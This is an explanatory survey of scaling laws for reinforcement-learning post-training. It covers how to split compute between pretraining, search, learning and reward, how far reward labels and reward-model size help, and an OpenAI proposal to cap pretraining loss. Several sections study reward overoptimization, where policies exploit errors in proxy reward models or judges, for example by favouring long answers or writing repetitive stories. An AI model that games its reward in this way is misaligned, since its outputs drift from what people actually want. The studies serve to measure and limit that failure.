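For a given amount of compute, larger models generally had lower failure rates. But at the top of the range, the 32-billion-parameter model at first had a lower failure rate than the 72-billion-parameter one, because each of its training steps took less compute. The law fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the progress of the largest. A law of the same form also fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

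The law of Tan and colleagues has no ceiling, so it implies that every model would reach a perfect score with enough compute. The run that Khatri and colleagues continued to 100,000 GPU-hours makes that hard to believe, so the law is best read as describing the rising part of the curve.

Their comparison also leaves out the compute used to pretrain each model. It suits a developer who can download any size of Qwen2.5 for free and has a fixed budget for reinforcement learning. A company that pretrains its own models has to count the compute for both stages.

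Problems turned out to be much more reusable than text. Tan and colleagues fixed the total number of problems processed and varied how many were unique. Repeating the same set of problems 25 times did no noticeable harm, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting. For text, estimates of how many epochs remain useful are often in the single digits. Problems are likely more reusable because the model writes new attempts each time it returns to one, so only the question and the answer are repeated.

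This training raised scores on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competitions, but barely changed them in coding and science, and the larger models became worse at a logic puzzle. The best split for mathematics may therefore be a poor one for a general-purpose model.

### Learning, searching and judging

Some rewards take compute of their own. A process reward model, for example, is a network that scores the individual steps of a solution. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide the budget accordingly:

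total compute = search + learning + reward

Search means generating attempts. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The runs within each comparison used about the same total compute.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs with rewards computed by simple rules devoted about 72% of the budget to learning. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, the best share fell to about 44%. The compute used by the reward model accounts for nearly all of this drop, so the drop is little evidence that richer feedback calls for less learning.

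By the 2N estimate, the 3-billion-parameter model uses 6 billion operations to generate a token, and the reward model uses 14 billion to read it. A learning share of 72% means about 15.4 billion operations of learning for every 6 billion of search. Adding the reward model's 14 billion brings the total to 35.4 billion and lowers the learning share to 44%, although the balance between learning and search has hardly changed.

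The best setting also depended on the test. Runs with the most learning usually had the highest accuracy on final answers, while runs with a moderate amount did best with a separate judge of reasoning quality. The final-answer scores are too close to rank the five types of reward. The best runs for each type scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, where chance alone gives an error of about 2 points. The models made only two attempts per problem, far fewer than in the other studies. Wilhelm and Kao do not claim that any one split is best, and the settings they picked from small trial runs did not improve results in held-out runs.

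### How much to spend on pretraining first

A developer who does both pretraining and reinforcement learning has to divide the budget between them. Shen, Li and colleagues published a scaling law that covers both stages in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026). They worked with chess, where they had enough compute to repeat the whole process many times.

They pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. The models then learned from examples to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally practised on puzzles by reinforcement learning. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Shen and colleagues ran this last stage on four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The pass rate followed

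R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

L is the loss after pretraining on D tokens, C_RL is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The first term is the pass rate a model would reach with C_ref, and it rises as L falls. The second term is the log-linear law again, with a slope g that increases with D and, more weakly, with model size. More pretraining therefore raises both the pass rate at C_ref and the gain from further reinforcement learning.

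The best division follows from comparing the two stages at the margin. Let h be the rate at which the pass rate rises per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, including the effect on the slope. One more unit of compute adds an amount proportional to g / C_RL if it goes to reinforcement learning and to h / C_pre if it goes to pretraining. At the best split these are equal, so

C_RL / C_pre = g / h

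As the budget grows, the slope g rises because the model has seen more tokens, and h falls because further pretraining brings smaller gains. Both changes favour reinforcement learning.

Shen and colleagues combined their law with a Chinchilla formula fitted to chess and searched hypothetical models of 20 million to 2 billion parameters for the best split at each compute budget. The best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. By the equation above, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was worth four times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute at the smaller budget, and 2.6 times as much at the larger. The number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla split for the pretraining compute, so adding reinforcement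 learning did not change the best ratio of tokens to parameters in any consistent way.

The trend also appears in the actual runs. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weak model, was a poor use of compute.

The percentages probably do not carry over to general language models. A chess model is pretrained only on the game it is later tested on, whereas a general model is pretrained mostly on other things. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher final score, and more tokens predicted faster improvement. This supports the form of the law, but an experiment with only one model size cannot confirm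 the percentages.

The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning has varied widely in practice. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

### One attempt or many

These shares are for a model that gets one attempt at each puzzle. Shen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. For all but the smallest model, reinforcement learning left this rate almost unchanged or lowered it slightly, and further pretraining was often a better use of compute. A developer who plans to sample many answers and keep the best should therefore devote a larger share of compute to pretraining.

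The chess models show how one score can rise without the other. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model was already likely to play. On hard puzzles, it made some very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones, so even 16 attempts may all fail in the same way.

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues found a similar narrowing in their Qwen model. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in its answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On many mathematics tests, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. Training can still help with many attempts on tasks where the original model almost never succeeds. On a planning task called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

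### A limit on loss

The gains from reinforcement learning are relevant to OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a shared safety measure. Pachocki published the company's loss figures with the proposal in November 2026, although they show competitors more of its progress. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal extends to industry-wide limits on AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems become and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

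The published figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The chess results give some support for using loss as a measure. Among models with the same large amount of reinforcement learning, ranking by pretraining loss gave almost exactly the same order as ranking by final pass rate, with a correlation of magnitude 0.99. But a limit on loss would not hold reinforcement learning constant. It would fix the first term of the joint law and let the second grow, so a developer at the limit would put all further compute into reinforcement learning. According to Ivanov, critics of the proposal often make the similar objection that models with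 the same perplexity will become more capable over time through advances outside pretraining, mainly in post-training.

A small model trained on many tokens can have the same loss as a large model trained on fewer, so a limit on perplexity would not distinguish them. But under the law, the slope g depends more on tokens than on size, so the small model would probably improve faster in reinforcement learning.

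If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models holds more widely, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit made later training the only way to improve. Companies would then put more effort into later training than they do today, and the slowdown would be smaller.

How much smaller depends on the ceiling. For the one chess model with runs long enough to estimate the ceiling, a lower pretraining loss also meant a higher ceiling, which suggests that a limit on loss would eventually limit what a given recipe can achieve. But Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of an 8-billion-parameter model by changing the recipe to use longer responses and more precise arithmetic, neither of which affects the pretrained model's perplexity.

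## How far do more reward labels and larger reward models help?

When no program can check a language model's answers, developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers and use its scores as the reward. More preference labels and larger reward models both improve the result, but with steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the number of labels makes a reward model about one percentage point more accurate at predicting those choices. A scaling law from September 2026 implies that a policy improves only about 25% more when its reward model is trained on 300,000 labels instead of 3,000.

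### Predicting people's choices

A reward model gives each response a score r. In most designs, the difference between two scores sets the predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on people's choices. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

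Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven such models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their data came from conversations in which paid workers picked the better of two replies. For choices about helpfulness, they fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × ln(N / 10^11) + 0.015 × ln(M / 80,000)

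where N is the number of parameters and M the number of labels. (They write only "log", but elsewhere in the paper they give log 64 as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm.) Doubling the labels adds 0.015 × 0.693, or 1.0 percentage point. Doubling the parameters adds half a point, so a model would have to be 4.4 times as large to gain as much as it would from twice the labels. By this fit, a 52-billion-parameter model is right 71.5% of the time with 80,000 labels and 72.6% with 160,000. Reaching 80% would take about 22 million.

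The fit does not hold for every kind of preference. Bai and colleagues found no simple trend on a dataset of judgements about summaries. Behaviour changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, perhaps because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

Other early evidence on labels was also mixed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing shares of four public datasets. More labels raised accuracy on held-out choices from the same dataset, though larger models gained less from them. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, extra labels often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores, and 10,000 labels from one dataset produced better results than 140,000 from another.

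Disagreement between people also limits accuracy. The same paper cites a project in which annotators agreed 73% of the time. If 84% of people would pick the same response, two of them agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of cases. A perfect model could then predict one annotator's choice at most 84% of the time, so a fit in which accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of M must eventually fail.

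### Training on votes and authorship

Having people label tens of millions of pairs is too expensive, so two groups tried substitutes in 2025. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange as labels for 15 million pairs of answers. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict which answer had more votes, then tested them on other preference data.

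| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spotting a planted error in a fluent answer | Loss fell as a power law at every size |
| Objective | Picking the correct answer in mathematics or coding | No test improved at 1.5 billion parameters, some did at 7 billion, all did at 72 billion |
| Subjective | Matching the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No lasting improvement at any size |

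Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the last row. People often favour longer answers, and a reward model learns this preference early in training. Theirs was soon right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of the others. Further training mostly improved the second figure. As the model relied less on length, it agreed less with judges who favour long answers. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of these tests. More training pairs still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

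Training on votes first also improved the results of later training on labeled comparisons. With 7,000 human comparisons, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one mathematics test from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gain was smaller, from 72.8% to 78.2%.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, needed no human judgements for the main stage of training a reward model. Their method, POLAR, trains the model on responses from many language models to recognise when two came from the same one. The researchers know which language model wrote each response, so producing these labels takes only computation. The reward model then learns which responses people like from a smaller set of human rankings. Once trained, it scores a response by comparing it with a good reference answer.

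For the first stage, five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters gave

L = 0.9 × N^−0.0425 and L = 2.4 × C^−0.0342

Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling the compute lowers it by 2.3%. If the best model for each budget stops at a fixed multiple of the loss it could reach with unlimited training, dividing the compute exponent by the parameter exponent gives an allocation exponent of 0.80. This is even higher than the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. It deserves similar suspicion, because it rests on small models and a formula that lets the loss fall towards zero. These laws also describe how well a model recognises authorship, which is only indirectly related to knowing what people prefer.

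Dou and colleagues found another reason not to rely on tests of how well reward models predict preferences. Their reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on these tests. But when they used each one to train Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, Llama's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 52.7% with the smaller reward model and to 56.3% with the larger.

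### A large model in the role of the human

Training a policy on a reward model's scores favours responses that score highly, including those that score too highly. Measuring how much this harms the responses would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model's scores as the true reward.

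They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks one, without any further training. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases they tracked the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

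R = d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n

R = d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here R is the gain over the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the loss exponents for text. The α term is the benefit of following the proxy, and the β term is the growing cost of its mistakes. Near the start d is small and the benefit dominates. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α / 2β, with a value of α² / 4β, and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it changes as follows:

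| Responses sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's own score rises with each row of such a table. This is overoptimization, an example of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

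For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement, so the two methods' KL values are not comparable. The reinforcement learning formula also fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as responses become less like the ones in the training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of typical answers but not of extremely long ones. Random errors alone would not be enough. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then the true reward rises on average by half of any increase in the score.

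Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000. This was a real forecast, but using 60 times as many responses raises the KL divergence only from about 6 nats to 10.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models raised the peak and delayed it. With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 labels, both best-of-n constants changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same at every size, while β fell as size increased. A small drop in β changes the peak substantially because β appears in an exponent. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to 6.4 and raises it from 1.8 to 2.2.

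Adding labels had a less regular effect. It raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean scaling law for it. Below about 2,000 labels, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, they all improved with more labels, and larger ones generally improved faster.

Repeating labels helped much less than collecting new ones. After one pass over 2,000 labels, the average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686, barely below the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Four passes lowered it to 0.684 and left the true reward unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different labels lowered it to 0.655 and produced a much better policy. In training on text, four passes over a modest dataset help nearly as much as four times the data. The test covered only dataset sizes near the 2,000-label threshold, so it does not show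 whether repetition would help with a larger set.

Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started at a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law, but the larger policy showed no sign of exploiting a given reward model faster.

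A developer can also collect labels in rounds, training a new reward model on responses from the latest policy each time. If α and β stayed the same in every round and the distances could be added together, k rounds would raise the final true reward by β × d × ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula cannot hold when k is very large because each round would be too short for the law to apply.

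The design's main weakness is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may make some of the same mistakes. The design also leaves out cases where people's labels don't reflect what they want.

Results with human labels look similar, though. Bai and colleagues split their labels in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. For much of the training, reward also rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as the α term implies.

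### The same rise and fall without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. It makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarization, using policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge.

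Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Policies that were free to move far were often best after a quarter of one pass through the labels. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO. This differs from the result for policy size above, but here the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy should also be a more accurate reward model.

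In the newest experiments, the reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to match the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on short stories. They then used these reward models' verdicts on fresh responses to train policies with DPO.

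| Policy | Judge | Elo according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 |

A judge can therefore be worth enlarging even when it is already bigger than the policy. A line fitted to 16 combinations gives 176 points for each doubling of the policy and 136 for each doubling of this kind of judge. Raychev and colleagues warn against using these figures as a rule for allocating compute, because the figures come from a sparse set of single runs.

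The judges in the table give only a verdict. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on held-out pairs of stories, yet training with them produced the weaker policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier checkpoint of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

However, the gold judge also gives verdicts without reasoning and comes from the same family of models, so it may favour policies trained by judges like itself. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42, which is close to chance. Highly rated policies could also write repetitive stories. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from the policy's best point began with the same line. The evidence that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness is stronger, because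 Dou and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues found the same with other methods.

### What a hundred times as many labels buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the law for labels that was missing in 2022. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{ln M, K})

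Improvement depends on the number of reward labels and how far the policy is allowed to move, but only the smaller of these two quantities counts. Increasing the larger one alone doesn't help.

The proof treats training as picking the best item from a large pool. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and for each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is suitable. The policy receives the M comparisons and picks a suitable response.

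One upper limit comes from K. A policy that ignores the labels picks responses whose rewards are average, and their distribution has thin, normal tails. A standard inequality then limits how much a policy within K nats of it can gain. For any positive number t,

gain ≤ K / t + t × σ² / 2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K) / σ, which gives a limit of σ × √(2K). This matches the square-root growth that earlier studies measured.

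The number of labels also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. At best it finds the top response among the roughly 2pM that are both labelled and suitable. The highest of m normal draws is on average at most σ × √(2 ln m) above the mean, so the gain cannot exceed σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The logarithm appears because extreme values are rare. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9.

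Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the responses. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response, or the best of a smaller random subset if K is tight. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit once M and K are large. Noisy labels do not change the form of the law, because a response's share of wins still indicates its approximate rank.

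The theory explains why gains level off but not why they fall, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the labels, and more optimization against such a proxy never lowers the expected true reward. It suggests letting K grow in step with ln M, so that each doubling of labels allows another 0.69 nats, but it doesn't determine the starting point. For 300,000 labels and p = 1, the construction gives a K of about 6.7 nats and the upper limit is about 13.3. In best-of-n sampling, these values correspond to roughly 2,000 and 1.6 million responses.

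To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each number of labels, they recorded the highest true reward reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. These are the results for the smallest proxy without label noise:

| Gain assumed to grow with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
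|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method, the R² of the square-root law ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. Without label noise, √(ln M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. For the smallest, the two were indistinguishable, and ln M fit slightly better with noisy labels. The researchers increased the number of labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results do not separate the value of more labels from that of more varied prompts. They did not test human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

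For 3,000 and 300,000 labels, the pure law gives

√(ln 300,000 / ln 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) ≈ 1.25

Using 100 times as many labels therefore improves the gain by about 25%, provided K is large enough not to limit it. Another 25% would take about 420 million labels. The true figure could differ, because the curves fitted to the experiments include an extra constant and the theory includes p. If only 1% of responses suited a given prompt, the same hundredfold increase would improve the gain by 53%.

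### Why no 20-to-1 rule follows

In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty B / D^β shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. With the refitted β of 0.366, each doubling of tokens removes 22% of the remaining penalty, and a hundredfold increase removes 81%. Under the new law, each doubling of labels raises the gain by a smaller percentage than the last. Going from 3,000 to 6,000 labels raises it by 4.2%, and going from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by 2.7%.

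The label law also has no parameter count to balance against the data. It relates the number of labels to K, the distance the policy may move, so it can serve as a guide to how far to optimise with a given number of labels, but not to how large the reward model should be.

The accuracy fit of Bai and colleagues includes both model size and the number of labels, but it has no balance point like Chinchilla's. If compute were the only constraint, N × M would be fixed, and shifting compute from parameters to labels would always raise the predicted accuracy, because the coefficient on labels (0.015) is larger than the one on parameters (0.007). Taken literally, the fit therefore implies that the best reward model would be tiny.

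A price for labels changes that. Let each label cost as much as δ FLOPs, and let each comparison contain T tokens, so that the total cost is M × (6NT + δ). Predicted accuracy for a given total is then highest when

6NT = δ × 0.007 / (0.015 − 0.007) ≈ 0.88 × δ

The budget does not appear in this equation, so by this fit the best size depends only on the price of a label, and all extra money should go to more labels. Suppose a label costs as much as 10^17 FLOPs and each comparison has 1,000 tokens. The equation then gives a best size of about 15 trillion parameters, nearly 300 times that of the largest model Bai and colleagues trained. The fit is not reliable at that size, but it suggests that when people supply the labels, saving training compute is a poor reason to choose a small reward model. Saving compute when running the model may be a better reason, since it has to score every rollout.
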